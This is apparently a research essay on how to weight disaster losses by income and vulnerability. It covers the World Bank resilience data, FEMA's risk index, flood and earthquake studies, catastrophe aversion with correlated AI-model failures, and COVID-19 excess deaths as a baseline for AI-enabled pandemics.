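| United States | $74,578 | 55 percent | $1.83 |

(The share of income from transfers is an estimate rather than an observation for Tajikistan, India and the United States, so Tajikistan's remarkable score needs some caution.)

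A country with 10 percent more income per person scores about 0.9 percentage points higher on resilience. According to Middelanis and colleagues, higher income helps indirectly, because richer countries have more formal jobs, more people with access to banking and broader social protection. This finding follows partly from how they measure well-being. If every income, asset, saving and loss in a country doubled, the well-being loss would double too, and resilience would stay the same. The method leaves out comparisons between countries, so it cannot show a direct benefit of higher income.

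The finding still matters for equity weights. Suppose an attack on a payment network costs two market traders $83 each. Both earn $2,000 a year, so each loses half a month's income. One covers the loss from savings and rebuilds them over the next twelve months. The other has no savings and halves her spending for a month. A weight based on income treats the two losses identically, although at η = 1.5 the harm is equivalent to about $86 for the first trader and $138 for the second.

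A weight based on income alone accounts for how much an extra dollar is worth to someone, but not for how far a given loss cuts into their spending, which depends on savings, steady wages and transfers. It may still be the best available option when an analyst knows nothing else about the victims, but it will understate the harm in Zambia relative to Tajikistan.

### Aid for the poorest fifth or for everyone

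The 2026 follow-up by Middelanis and colleagues compares ways of spending money on disaster aid and includes the smaller, more frequent disasters that the 2025 study left out. Two of the simulated schemes each cost about $11.5 billion a year. One pays only affected households in the poorest fifth, and each payment equals half the average damage in that group. The other pays every affected household a fifth as much.

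| Yearly benefit | Larger payments to the poorest fifth | Smaller payments to everyone affected |
|---|---|---|
| Consumption losses avoided | $17 billion | $24 billion |
| Well-being losses avoided | $157 billion | $74 billion |
| Years in extreme poverty avoided | 4.5 million | 2.2 million |

A government that counts consumption in plain dollars (η = 0) would pay everyone, but with η at 1.5 it would pay only the poorest fifth.

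Covering more people can even reduce well-being. When aid is proportional to damage and replaces half of it, extending coverage from the poorest 80 percent to the whole population lowers the benefit from $323 billion to $318 billion. Everyone helps pay for the aid in proportion to income, and the cost to poorer households outweighs what the richest fifth gain.

These results assume that officials can identify the poor perfectly and at no cost. A real programme would miss some of the poorest fifth, which weakens the case for the narrow scheme. The model also leaves out deaths and harm to health or schooling, and it assumes that households always recover from one disaster before the next strikes.

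### Multiplying losses by a vulnerability score

A model of every household's recovery needs a lot of data. FEMA's National Risk Index replaces most of it with two scores. In general form, the equation is

risk index = expected annual loss × social vulnerability ÷ community resilience

American City & County's *The 10 counties most at risk of natural hazards* explains that the expected annual loss for each of 18 natural hazards is calculated by multiplying exposure, frequency and the share of value lost in past events. This loss includes damage to buildings, farms and people, measured in dollars. Social vulnerability covers characteristics such as poverty and education that leave people more open to harm. Community resilience combines 49 indicators of how well a place prepares for hazards and recovers from them, so "resilience" here means something different from the World Bank's ratio.

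Vulnerability scores can include things that an income weight misses, such as poor housing. But a score that ranks places correctly may still be unsuitable for multiplying dollar losses. For that, a county with a score of 80 has to suffer exactly twice as much harm per dollar as a county with a score of 40, and nothing in how a typical score is constructed ensures this.

Suppose one county has an expected loss of $10 million and a vulnerability score of 50, and another has an expected loss of $6 million and a score of 80. Multiplying loss by score gives 500 and 480, so the first county ranks higher. If the analyst moves the scale's zero point by subtracting 20 from every score, the products become 300 and 360, and the second county ranks higher, although nobody's circumstances have changed. Changing the reference income of an equity weight never alters a ranking in this way.

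FEMA released the index in 2020. A 2022 law requires the government to publish risk ratings that consider potential losses, social vulnerability and community resilience, and FEMA uses the index to comply. In December 2025, FEMA moved the index into another of its online tools and replaced the index's measure of social vulnerability, which came from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, with one from the Census Bureau. *Disaster Risk* (2026), a report by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, examined the change. An expert group had found the Census measure unsuitable in 2022, partly because it might rate vulnerable communities as less vulnerable and less vulnerable ones as more so. FEMA officials told the auditors that they adopted it "to better align with administration priorities" while still complying with the law.

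The switch changed the vulnerability values of more than half of all counties. According to GAO, FEMA did not test how it affected the final risk scores. The Department of Homeland Security, FEMA's parent department, replied that it had done a sensitivity analysis and that more were unnecessary because it planned no further updates to the index's data. As of May 2026, FEMA had no plan to update the index, although the law requires a review at least every five years.

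### A test on Italian floods

The European Union publishes a Local Vulnerability Index for each province or similar area. In the preprint *Ranking the wrong places*, Blando (2026) checks whether Italian provinces with high scores lose more in floods.

The main test uses 317 records of flood losses from 2005 to 2024, covering 66 events and 96 provinces. Blando compares provinces affected by the same flood, measures each province's loss relative to its economy, and adjusts for rainfall or runoff, buildings, population and income. A province's "revealed vulnerability" is the part of its loss that these factors don't explain, averaged over its floods.

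The rank correlation between the published index and revealed vulnerability is 0.08, where 1 would mean the same order and 0 no relation. It stays between −0.06 and 0.09 across 36 versions of the test. The correlation is weak partly because 19 of the index's 49 components have the same value for every Italian province, and partly because the index mostly measures economic development, which is almost unrelated to revealed vulnerability.

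Blando then kept the components and chose new weights using past losses, excluding each province from the data used to rank it. This raised the correlation to 0.49. Because the loss records are noisy, even a perfect ranking could reach only about 0.74. Reweighting the components without using past losses produced a worse ranking than the published one.

A second test imitates real forecasts. For each starting year from 2010 to 2020, Blando rebuilt nine rankings and compared them with the floods that followed. (The correlations use only the starting years to 2014.)

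| Ranking | Share of later damage in its top ten provinces | Correlation with later revealed vulnerability |
|---|---|---|
| Published index | 16 percent | 0.03 |
| Random order | 20 percent | 0 |
| Components reweighted on past losses | 29 percent | 0.42 |
| National flood hazard map | 44 percent | 0.29 |

The flood map best predicts where damage will occur, which is what a planner needs to know when deciding where to build flood walls. The reweighted components are better at predicting which provinces lose more from the same flooding.

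The evidence that the published index fails is stronger than the evidence that the alternatives work. The median province had only three floods in the data, and the advantage of the reweighted components in the second test narrowly misses the usual threshold for statistical significance. The flood map dates from 2021, after the forecasts it is supposed to inform, although an earlier edition did about as well in a separate test. Satellite images suggest that the loss register omits about three-quarters of the places where floodwater was visible. Across 1,142 areas in Europe, reweighting raised the correlation from about zero to 0.32, a smaller gain than in Italy.

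Blando tests how much a province loses, not how much harm each lost euro does. An index can fail that test and still be useful as a weight. One sign of this in the Italian data is that, among provinces with the same income and past losses, those with higher vulnerability scores have less private insurance. People without insurance usually suffer more from the same damage.

But justifying the multiplication in FEMA's formula requires evidence about harm per dollar, which can't come from studies of damage. A suitable test would compare the scores with changes in household spending after a disaster. The World Bank's well-being losses need the same test because they are based on assumptions about recovery rather than observed recoveries. The World Bank model has the advantage that researchers can check each assumption separately, for example by comparing its recovery times with actual ones.

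### The inputs for an AI event

Much of the World Bank's data describes households and would be just as useful for analyzing an AI catastrophe, but the hazard data would not be.

| Input | Data used for natural disasters | Use for an AI event |
|---|---|---|
| Incomes of each fifth of the population | National accounts and household surveys | Available |
| Savings | Survey of financial access | Available, but an attack on banks could make savings unusable |
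| Income from transfers, remittances and capital | Social protection data, with estimates for missing countries | Available, but payments could stop |
| Expected loss in each country | Global catastrophe model | Missing |
| Which income groups the event affects | Maps of people exposed to floods and cyclones | Missing |
| Share of assets or income that victims lose | Building types and materials | Missing |
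| Protection and warning | Flood defences and early warning systems | Missing |
| Deaths and illness | Not in the model | Needed for a pandemic |

An analyst could fill some of these gaps with invented scenarios, but the second and third steps of the model also need changes. A cyberattack can stop a business from earning while leaving its property intact. The analyst would have to start from lost income instead of asset losses, which requires knowing how long the disruption lasts and whose work depends on the affected systems.

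The recovery step also fits poorly, because a household can decide how quickly to repair its house after a flood but not when a bank restores its records. Engineers would have to estimate how long an outage lasts, and the model could then calculate how far each group cuts its spending during that time.

The largest error could come from the savings and aid that normally protect people. Middelanis and colleagues recommend mobile wallets as a way to send aid quickly after a disaster. If an AI-assisted attack disabled those wallets, it would block people's savings, remittances from relatives and government aid at the same time. A country with good banking and social protection scores well in the World Bank's data, but it could lose part of that resilience in such an attack. The analyst would need to reduce savings and transfers in the model by the share that passes through the affected network.

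For an engineered pathogen, the model could estimate the harm from lost wages, but an analyst would have to value the deaths separately. The analyst could give each death the same value and add the total to the well-being loss only if both used the same reference income. The World Bank's figures use a different reference income for every country, so the analyst would first have to convert them to a common one.

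## Equal totals, concentrated or spread: earthquake risk and large household losses

Equity weights vary with income, so people with the same income get the same weight. A weighted total is therefore the same whether a thousand of them bear a given loss or a million do. For monetary losses, an analyst can correct this with the utility function that produced the weights. Deaths are harder to handle, because the loss of a life does not vary in size from one victim to another as a loss of income varies between households.

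### When a loss is too big for a weight

Because an equity weight is the slope of the utility curve before the loss, it counts every lost dollar as if it were the first. The exact harm is the difference between utility before and after. Take someone with income y who loses a share s of it. Subtracting the two utilities and dividing by marginal utility at y gives the loss in dollars at that person's own income:

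exact loss = y × [(1 − s)^(1−η) − 1] / (η − 1)

At η = 1 the formula becomes −y × ln(1 − s). To compare victims with different incomes, the analyst then multiplies this result by the usual equity weight.

Suppose, for illustration, that an attack on a banking network costs people who earn $12,000 a year a total of $1 billion.

| Who bears the $1 billion | Loss per person | η = 1 | η = 1.4 | η = 2 |
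|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 million people | $100 | $1.00 billion | $1.01 billion | $1.01 billion |
| 1 million people | $1,000 | $1.04 billion | $1.06 billion | $1.09 billion |
| 100,000 people | $10,000 | $2.15 billion | $3.14 billion | $6 billion |

(The reference income here is $12,000.)

For small losses, the weight understates the harm by roughly η/2 times the share of income lost. When people lose a tenth of their income and η is 1.4, that is about 7 percent, an error most analysts could accept. When people lose five-sixths of their income, the weight understates the harm by more than half, even at η = 1. Ignoring this is about as large an error as recording the victims' income as $12,000 when it was really $5,600.

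The table assumes that the whole loss comes out of one year's spending. If each of the 100,000 victims could borrow $10,000 without interest and repay $1,000 a year for ten years, the harm at η = 1 would fall from $2.15 billion to $1.04 billion. Insurance could reduce it further. A fund that collected $100 from each of 10 million people and paid $10,000 to each victim would replace the losses in the table's last row with those in its first. The extra $1.15 billion of harm therefore depends on whether the victims have credit, savings or insurance that still works.

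The formula also counts losing one's entire income as infinitely bad if η is 1 or more, whereas in practice people sell things, move in with relatives or get food aid. An analyst therefore has to assume some minimum level of consumption, and the choice matters most when η is high. If people on $12,000 lose everything but can still consume $1,000 a year, the harm to each is about $30,000 at η = 1 and $132,000 at η = 2. With a minimum of $500, it rises to $38,000 and $276,000.

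### An earthquake in the San Francisco Bay Area

Markhvida et al. (2020), in *Quantification of disaster impacts through household well-being losses*, simulated a magnitude 7.2 earthquake on the Hayward fault in the San Francisco Bay Area, a region of 7.6 million people. They generated 500 maps of possible ground shaking and estimated building damage in 1,577 census tracts. They then used an economic model to trace the disruption through 15 industries and estimate lost wages. From these results, they calculated household spending over ten years as people lost wages, paid for repairs and used up their savings. They converted the utility lost from reduced spending into dollars at the mean Bay Area income, so their well-being losses include both an income weight and the extra harm from deep losses.

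The average simulated earthquake destroys $115 billion of assets, equal to 15 percent of the region's annual output. Insurance covers only 7 percent of the housing losses.

| | Share of asset losses | Share of well-being losses |
|---|---|---|
| Poorest quarter of households | 19 percent | 41 percent |
| Richest quarter of households | 35 percent | 15 percent |

A dollar of asset loss therefore goes with about five times as much harm in the poorest quarter as in the richest. These shares combine the effects of income, savings, lost wages and slow repairs. A comparison of two cities helps to separate them. Berkeley and Hayward have similar losses of housing and wages, but Hayward's well-being losses are two and a half times as large. Average income is $52,260 in Berkeley and $34,720 in Hayward. That gap alone would give Hayward's losses a relative weight of 1.5 at η = 1 and about 2.3 at η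 = 2, so an income weight falls short at any value in the usual range. Hayward's residents also have smaller savings, $4,410 each against $6,110, and have to cut their spending further. (City averages hide differences between neighbourhoods, which could account for part of the remainder.)

The choice of measure affects which policy looks best:

| Policy | Change in uninsured housing losses | Change in well-being losses |
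|---|---|---|
| Strengthen apartment buildings from before 1975 | −8 percent | −8 percent |
| Raise earthquake insurance from 13 to 40 percent of homeowners | −16 percent | −7 percent |
| Pay unemployment benefits for 18 months instead of 6 | None | −6 percent |

Insurance cuts the uninsured losses twice as much as stronger buildings do, but reduces harm slightly less. It pays homeowners, while many of the people who suffer most are tenants, and it does not speed up repairs. Insuring the poorest households reduces harm twice as much as insuring the richest. Markhvida et al. did not compare the costs of the three policies, so their results cannot show which is the best value for money.

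The study probably still understates the effect of concentration, because it uses average damage and savings for each census tract, which typically has about 4,000 people. If half the households in a tract lose 40 percent of their income and the other half lose nothing, the average loss is 20 percent. The harm is 14 percent higher at η = 1, and 33 percent higher at η = 2, than if every household had lost 20 percent. Markhvida et al. acknowledge that averaging can hide very poor households that fall below subsistence.

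The model also leaves out deaths, although preventing collapses is a major reason to strengthen a building.

### Three buildings and one expected death

Blanchet, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Equity and Aggregate Ambiguity*, imagine a planner dividing a fixed budget among three buildings before an earthquake. Suppose one person lives in each building and dies if it collapses. The planner can protect two buildings completely and leave the third to certain collapse, which gives survival chances of (1, 1, 0), or protect all three equally, which gives (2/3, 2/3, 2/3). Either way, the expected number of deaths is one.

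With the unequal plan, exactly one person dies. With the equal plan, the number of deaths depends on how the collapses are related.

| Deaths | Unequal plan | Equal plan, independent collapses | Equal plan, common cause |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 8/27 | 2/3 |
| 1 | 1 | 12/27 | 0 |
| 2 | 0 | 6/27 | 0 |
| 3 | 0 | 1/27 | 1/3 |

The chance of losing all three people is under 4 percent if the buildings fail independently, but 33 percent if they all stand on the same soil and fail together. Each person's own risk is the same in both cases.

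Ralph Keeney, a decision theorist, showed in *Equity and Public Risk* (1980) that risk equity always conflicts with catastrophe aversion when individual risks are independent, because equalising the risks makes it more likely that many people die together. Suppose that one person has a 10 percent chance of dying and another has a 50 percent chance. The chance that both die is 0.1 × 0.5, or 5 percent. If the planner gives each of them a 30 percent chance instead, the chance that both die rises to 9 percent. The chance that nobody dies also rises, from 45 to 49 percent, and the chance of exactly one death falls from 50 to 42 percent. Making risks more equal always shifts probability from intermediate death tolls towards the lowest and highest ones. Anyone who always prefers the equal plan must therefore accept more uncertainty about the number of deaths.

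The risks people face in real disasters are rarely independent. *Catastrophe Aversion and Risk Equity in an Interdependent World* (Bernard, Rheinberger and Treich, 2018) extends Keeney's result to cases where one person's death makes another's more or less likely. *Attitudes Toward Catastrophe* (Rheinberger and Treich, 2016) describes an earlier version of that paper, which found that the conflict between risk equity and catastrophe aversion persists if transferring risk between two people leaves the correlation between their risks unchanged or raises it, but can disappear if the transfer lowers the correlation.

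Suppose that the two people in the last example live below the same dam. There is a 10 percent chance of a large breach, which kills both, and a 40 percent chance of a small one, which kills only the person on lower ground. If the planner replaces the dam with two separate barriers that fail independently, each with a probability of 30 percent, the two people's risks become equal and the chance of losing both falls from 10 to 9 percent. Both preferences now favour the barriers, although the expected number of deaths stays at 0.6.

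Planners often know each person's risk fairly well but have little idea how the risks are connected. Blanchet and colleagues prove that, in this situation, making risks more equal always widens the range of possible outcomes. The equal plan can produce every distribution of deaths that the unequal one can, as well as others. Suppose the planner draws lots to decide which of the three buildings to leave unprotected. Everyone then has a two-thirds chance of survival, as in the equal plan, but exactly one person dies, as in the unequal plan. The equal plan also allows for the buildings failing independently or from a common cause.

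The choice between the plans depends on how cautious the planner is. If the planner measures harm by the square of the number of deaths, which penalises large disasters, the unequal plan scores 1. The equal plan scores 1 with the lottery, 1.67 with independent collapses and 3 with a common cause. A planner who assumes the worst will therefore reject the equal plan, while one who assumes the best will be indifferent. But the theorem assumes that the planner knows nothing about how the risks are connected. Evidence from an engineer that the buildings stand on different soil would narrow the range, perhaps enough to make the equal plan acceptable.

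*Evaluating Decision Strategies for Equity of Public Risks* (Keeney and Winkler, 1985) distinguishes fairness in the process that exposes people to risk from fairness in who eventually dies. The lottery is fair in the first sense but not the second, because one person faces certain death once the planner has drawn lots.

### One AI model in many places

Copies of an AI model have the same weights, so a flaw that causes a fatal error in one hospital may cause the same error in every hospital that gives the model similar inputs. A faulty update can reach every copy within hours, and an attacker who finds a way to manipulate one copy can try it on the rest.

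Suppose 1,000 hospitals each use an AI system that has a 1 in 1,000 chance each year of making an error that kills one patient. The expected number of deaths is one a year. If the errors are independent, the chance of five or more deaths in a year is about 0.4 percent, and ten or more is almost impossible. If all the hospitals use one model that fails everywhere at once, there is a 1 in 1,000 chance each year of 1,000 deaths. Deploying that model in more hospitals makes the worst case larger without making it less likely.

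If only a tenth of each hospital's risk comes from a shared flaw, that flaw accounts for a tenth of expected deaths but almost all of the chance of more than ten deaths. A catastrophe model that lists each hospital's failures as separate events would get the average annual loss right but badly underestimate the tail of the exceedance curve. Its catalogue needs to include an event in which the hospitals' shared AI model fails at all of them at once.

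Bernard and colleagues' exception suggests a remedy, which is to use more than one model. Giving poorly equipped hospitals the same model as the best ones makes protection more equal but exposes them all to the same flaws. If half the hospitals used an unrelated model with the same error rate, protection would still be equal and a single flaw could kill at most 500 people. Failures would be twice as frequent, though, so expected deaths would not change, and a planner who is neutral about catastrophes would have no reason to pay for the second model.

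Common causes also increase financial harm, because one failure can reduce a household's wages, savings and remittances at the same time. Suppose a trader suffers four losses, each a fifth of her annual income. If they come in separate years and she recovers in between, the total harm at η = 1 equals 0.89 of a year's income. If all four come in the same year, it equals 1.61 years' income, nearly twice as much, even though she loses the same amount of money.

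### Should a death count for more because many people die?

The formula for large financial losses gives more weight to the ten-thousandth dollar a person loses than to the first, because by then the person is poorer. This doesn't justify giving extra weight to deaths in a big disaster, since the ten-thousandth person to die loses no more than the first.

The way people value risks to their own lives is a closer parallel. The value of a statistical life is also a slope, because it comes from small changes in risk. Rheinberger and Treich point out that someone facing certain death might pay almost anything to escape it, which standard cost-benefit analysis misses when it multiplies expected deaths by a single value. This supports extra concern for the person in the unprotected building, but it gives no reason to weigh deaths more heavily when neighbours die on the same day.

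*A critical look at risk assessments for global catastrophes* discusses an upper bound of 2 in 100 million on the chance that an experiment causes a global catastrophe. If the catastrophe killed everyone in a world of 8 billion people, that bound would amount to 160 expected deaths. Few people would allow an experiment that was certain to kill 160 people, so the bound is too weak even without any aversion to catastrophe. The paper argues for a still lower risk by analogy with insurance, which people buy even though they expect to pay in more than they get back. This analogy is less convincing, because people insure themselves to avoid becoming poor, and that reason doesn't apply to a count of deaths.

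A better argument for extra weight is the harm to survivors. Rheinberger and Treich describe an example from Cass Sunstein, in which three problems each cause 200 expected deaths. The first is certain to kill 200 people, the second has an even chance of killing 400, and the third has a one in a million chance of killing 200 million, about two-thirds of the American population. Sunstein would deal with the third problem first, because losing most of a country harms society far more than a million times as much as losing 200 people. That seems right, because hospitals, food supply and government would fail, and many survivors would die as a result.

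But an analyst can count those later deaths directly. Raising the value of the first 200 million deaths to account for them hides the assumption about social collapse in a multiplier that nobody can check.

Such a multiplier can also lead to more deaths. Some European regulators limit how often accidents of each size may happen, and a catastrophe-averse limit requires an accident with ten times as many deaths to be more than ten times rarer. Suppose a regulator measures an accident's harm as the number of deaths raised to the power 1.2. Each death in a 10,000-death disaster then counts as 6.3 deaths. The regulator would rather remove a 1 in 10,000 yearly chance of that disaster, which saves one expected life a year, than prevent six accidents a year that each kill one person.

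Catastrophe aversion can even lead a regulator to reject what everyone at risk would choose. Suppose that 1,000 people each face an independent 1 percent risk of death, and a new safety system would replace these risks with a single 0.9 percent chance that all of them die. The system makes each person safer and lowers expected deaths from ten to nine. The regulator with the 1.2 exponent would still reject it, because its score is more than twice as bad. People who care only about their own survival would have good reason to complain. Those who also worry about their children growing up without any surviving relatives or neighbours might agree with the regulator.

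Surveys provide little evidence of catastrophe aversion. Rheinberger and Treich list 19 results from studies of choices about other people's lives. Thirteen show a preference for the option with more risk of many deaths at once, three show the opposite and three are mixed. When researchers asked 222 people about the London Underground, 20 percent said 25 to 30 deaths in one accident were worse than the same number in separate accidents, and 67 percent said the separate accidents were worse.

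The evidence on whether people prefer concentrated or spread risk is fragile, because a replication reversed the original result. Hammerton and colleagues, in *Technical Note—Equity and Public Risk* (1982), asked whether it is better to sacrifice one unidentified person out of 100 or to expose each of the 100 to an independent 1 percent risk. Of their 118 respondents, 100 chose the sacrifice. In a later replication by Keller and Sarin, 42 of 53 chose the shared risk.

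Some studies may not measure attitudes to catastrophe at all. Keller and Sarin (1988), in *Equity in Social Risk*, found that people consider how deaths are distributed as well as how many there are. In one of their questions, a health officer can divide a limited supply of serum equally among 100 islanders, leaving each with a 10 percent risk of death, or unequally, leaving the 50 northerners with a 5 percent risk and the 50 southerners with a 15 percent risk. All but one of the 53 respondents chose equal doses. Rheinberger and Treich count this as acceptance of catastrophe, since equal doses make very high and very low death tolls slightly more likely. But the variance of the death toll is 9 with equal doses and 8.75 with unequal ones, a difference no respondent is likely to have noticed, so they almost certainly chose equal doses for fairness.

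Most of the questions also involve fewer than 1,000 deaths. The answers are reasonable evidence against a large multiplier for rail crashes, but very weak evidence about the multiplier for an engineered pandemic.

### Deaths in a small community

If losing two-thirds of a nation is worse than the sum of the individual deaths, the same might be true of a village of 300 people that loses 200. The survivors could lose their school, their clinic and the people who know how to run the water supply. By this reasoning, 200 deaths in one village are worse than 200 deaths scattered across a large country.

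An example from the economist Thomas Schelling shows how much relationships matter. A family of four must fly, and one of four aircraft is defective, but nobody knows which. Each person has a three in four chance of surviving however they split up. If they fly separately, one of them will die and the other three will grieve. If they fly together, there is a three in four chance that nobody dies and a one in four chance that everyone does. Schelling thought they should fly together, and that society should encourage it. The American president and vice-president, by contrast, travel separately because other people depend on one of them surviving.

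Bereavement therefore gives no simple rule about concentrated deaths. Suppose that everyone in the village of 300 knows everyone else, and count each pair in which one person dies and the other survives. There are 20,000 such pairs after 100 deaths, 22,500 after 150, and none if the whole village dies. Measuring only grief would rank the destruction of the whole village below the loss of half its people, which is absurd because it ignores the lives themselves and anything that existed only there, such as a language.

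A weight based on the share of a community that dies has a different problem, because it depends on where someone draws the community's boundary. The 200 deaths are 67 percent of the village but less than 0.1 percent of a surrounding district of 300,000 people, so they could get a very large weight or almost none. A person in a big city would also always count for less than a villager. Giving every death the same value avoids these problems, and other losses, such as orphaned children, a closed clinic or a language with no remaining speakers, can be listed separately. Readers who disagree about how much each loss matters could still agree on the facts.

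## Pandemic deaths across countries as a guide to AI-enabled outbreaks

No AI-assisted pandemic has happened, so estimates of which countries would bear the deaths have to start from natural pandemics. In the largest public randomised trial so far, *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026), novices with AI models were not significantly more likely to complete a virus-related laboratory workflow than novices with only the internet. However, Anthropic reported in its June 2026 system card for Claude Mythos 5 that without safeguards the model could significantly help well-resourced attackers, although it judged that the model had not crossed the threshold for novel chemical or biological weapons.

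### COVID-19 deaths by income group

Excess mortality is the number of deaths above what past trends would predict. It includes people who died of COVID-19 without being tested and people who died because hospitals were full. *World health statistics 2026* (2026), from the World Health Organization (WHO), estimates 22.1 million excess deaths for 2020 to 2023, with a 95 percent uncertainty interval of 20.6 to 23.6 million. Countries reported only 7.0 million COVID-19 deaths.

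PAHO's *14.9 million excess deaths associated with the COVID-19 pandemic* gives the shares from an earlier WHO estimate, for 2020 and 2021 only. (PAHO is the Pan American Health Organization, WHO's office for the Americas.)

| Income group | Share of deaths, 2020–21 | Share of deaths, 2020–23 | Deaths, 2020–23 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 4 percent | 4 percent | 0.9 million |
| Lower-middle | 53 percent | 37 percent | 8.2 million |
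| Upper-middle | 28 percent | 35 percent | 7.7 million |
| High | 15 percent | 24 percent | 5.3 million |

Part of the change between the columns comes from Russia and Indonesia moving up to higher income groups. The 2026 report uses the World Bank's groups for fiscal year 2026, which put Russia in the high-income group and Indonesia in the upper-middle-income group. Each country had just over a million excess deaths in 2020 and 2021, about 7 percent of the world total. The rest of the change comes from deaths in 2022 and 2023, revised data and other countries that changed group. An equity weight calculated from each country's own income avoids the jumps caused by reclassification, because a small rise in income changes the weight only slightly.

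*The WHO estimates of excess mortality associated with the COVID-19 pandemic* (Msemburi, Karlinsky and colleagues, 2022) explains the method behind the earlier figures. The researchers projected each country's expected deaths, mostly from records for 2015 to 2019, and subtracted them from the actual deaths. But only 100 of 194 countries had monthly national death counts. For most of the others, the researchers used a statistical model to predict how far deaths had risen, based on reported COVID-19 deaths, test results, temperature, lockdowns, diabetes, heart disease and whether the country was rich.

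India had usable records for only 17 of its 36 states and territories. Msemburi and colleagues scaled these up to the whole country and estimated 4.74 million deaths, almost a third of the world total, with an interval from 3.31 to 6.45 million. The width of that interval exceeds their estimated death toll for all high-income countries combined.

Even with good death records, estimates of excess deaths can be wrong, because researchers have to estimate how many deaths to expect without the pandemic. The first calculation put Germany's excess deaths at 195,000. Msemburi and colleagues cut this to 122,000 after they dropped an adjustment to the records and fitted a simpler trend.

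Estimates of COVID-19 deaths differ by more than their stated uncertainty. *Estimating excess mortality due to the COVID-19 pandemic*, from the Institute for Health Metrics and Evaluation, gives 18.2 million deaths for 2020 and 2021. The lower bound of its interval, 17.1 million, is above WHO's upper bound of 16.6 million. Msemburi and colleagues, who have a competing model, call the institute's approach "unprincipled and not transparent". The institute's later figures, in *Global age-sex-specific mortality, life expectancy, and population estimates*, add up to 15.9 million, much closer to WHO's estimate.

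The low-income share, 4 percent, is the least reliable number in the table because it is almost entirely modelled, with little data to check it against. According to WHO, no low-income country supplied death data that were at least half complete during the pandemic, while more than 90 percent of high-income countries did. *Excess mortality during the COVID-19 pandemic in low-and lower-middle-income countries* reviews 24 studies, only five of them from low-income countries. One of those five used new grave plots to estimate deaths in part of Yemen.

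### Age, health care, vaccines and records

People aged 65 and over accounted for 65 percent of the excess deaths, and rich countries have older populations. In 2021 the high-income and lower-middle-income groups both had crude rates of around 150 excess deaths per 100,000 people. Age standardisation recalculates each rate as though every group had the same mix of ages. WHO reports that this adjustment makes the high-income rate substantially lower and the lower-middle-income rate considerably higher.

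Age and existing illness alone could have produced a tenfold gap in the opposite direction. In *Predicted COVID-19 fatality rates*, Ghisolfi, Almås and colleagues (2020) adjusted rich-country death rates for age, sex and other illnesses, and predicted that COVID-19 would kill 0.11 percent of infected people in western sub-Saharan Africa and 1.07 percent in high-income Asia Pacific. These predictions assume hospitals as good as those in rich countries, so the researchers treat them as lower bounds for poorer regions.

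In poorer countries with young populations, older people fared much worse than the overall death rate suggests. *COVID-19 Mortality and Progress Toward Vaccinating Older Adults* attributes 52 percent of the world's excess deaths among people aged 60 and over in 2020 and 2021 to lower-middle-income countries. Excess deaths in those countries came to about 1 in 100 people of that age each year.

Madden (2026), in *Covid-19 related excess mortality*, found a rank correlation of −0.69 between age-adjusted excess mortality and output per person in a selection of countries, so richer countries generally did better. Adjusting for age hardly changed the countries' order, but this is weak evidence about the world as a whole, because the countries come from a database that requires prompt, detailed death records, and most countries with such records have fairly old populations. The correlation also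 can't separate the effect of hospitals from the effects of other advantages of wealth, such as jobs that people can do from home.

The change in deaths over time is consistent with the timing of vaccination. High-income countries had the highest crude death rate in 2020, before vaccines were widely available. Msemburi and colleagues describe how, in 2021, infections outpaced vaccination in many large populations with little prior exposure, and more dangerous variants such as Delta spread. World excess deaths more than doubled, with a catastrophic wave in India in the middle of the year. Excess mortality doesn't measure how many of those deaths earlier vaccination would have prevented.

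Reported COVID-19 deaths understate poor countries' share of the toll because those countries' death records are less complete. Estimated excess deaths were more than ten times reported COVID-19 deaths in 73 percent of low-income countries and 31 percent of lower-middle-income ones. In most higher-income countries, the ratio was below two. An analyst who fits a catastrophe model to reported deaths will therefore predict far too few deaths in poor countries.

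Pandemic deaths also varied widely among countries in the same income group. Peru's deaths in 2020 and 2021 were 97 percent above the expected number, while Australia, Japan and New Zealand kept infections and excess deaths low throughout. Models should use country-level data where it is available.

### Expected losses from pandemic influenza

Fan, Jamison and Summers (2017), in *Pandemic risk*, estimated before COVID-19 what influenza pandemics cost in an average year. They used an exceedance curve in which severity, s, is the number of extra deaths per 10,000 people in a year. The yearly chance of a pandemic at least that severe is

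r(s) = [1 + m(1 − f)s]^−[1 + 1/(1 − f)]

Here m sets the scale and f sets how fast the chance falls as severity rises. Fan and colleagues estimated f at −2, which makes the exponent −4/3. At the severe end of this curve, a pandemic ten times as deadly is about 22 times rarer. Each tenfold step up in severity therefore adds nearly half as many expected deaths as the step below it.

The historical evidence behind the curve is thin. Six pandemics since the 1700s each killed between 0.03 and 0.08 percent of the world's population, and the 1918 pandemic killed at least 1.1 percent. A model built for insurers puts the yearly chance of an outbreak on the 1918 scale at 0.5 to 1 percent. Fan and colleagues assigned severe pandemics an expected 0.93 deaths per 10,000 people a year and moderate ones 0.05. Together these come to 720,000 deaths a year, about 95 percent of them from severe pandemics. (The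 calculation includes no catastrophe aversion.)

The study valued deaths using a value of a statistical life that is higher for younger and richer people. The expected loss came to about $500 billion a year, or 0.6 percent of world income. Earlier studies had counted only lost income, which averages about $80 billion a year. The deaths account for the other part, about $420 billion, or roughly $580,000 each.

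| Income group | Expected deaths a year | Share of deaths | Expected loss as a share of national income |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 120,000 | 17 percent | 1.1 percent |
| Lower-middle | 390,000 | 54 percent | 1.6 percent |
| Upper-middle | 180,000 | 25 percent | 1.0 percent |
| High | 28,000 | 4 percent | 0.3 percent |

Lower-middle-income countries lose about five times the share of their income that high-income countries do. At η = 1, the weighted world loss is the average percentage loss per person. That average is about 1.1 percent, using rough 2015 populations of 0.6 billion in low-income, 2.9 billion in lower-middle-income, 2.6 billion in upper-middle-income and 1.2 billion in high-income countries. Weighting nearly doubles the loss if average world income is the reference.

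The poorest countries have the highest expected death rate but lose a smaller share of income than lower-middle-income countries. Using the same rough populations, the loss per death is about 60 times average income in low-income countries and at least 120 times in the other groups. The value of a statistical life (VSL) used in these figures probably falls faster than income in the poorest countries. If so, equity weights at η = 1 would still count a death there about half as much as one elsewhere. Fan and colleagues acknowledge that valuing deaths in money by age and income is controversial. They report that their main findings held when they changed the link between income and the VSL and when they ignored age.

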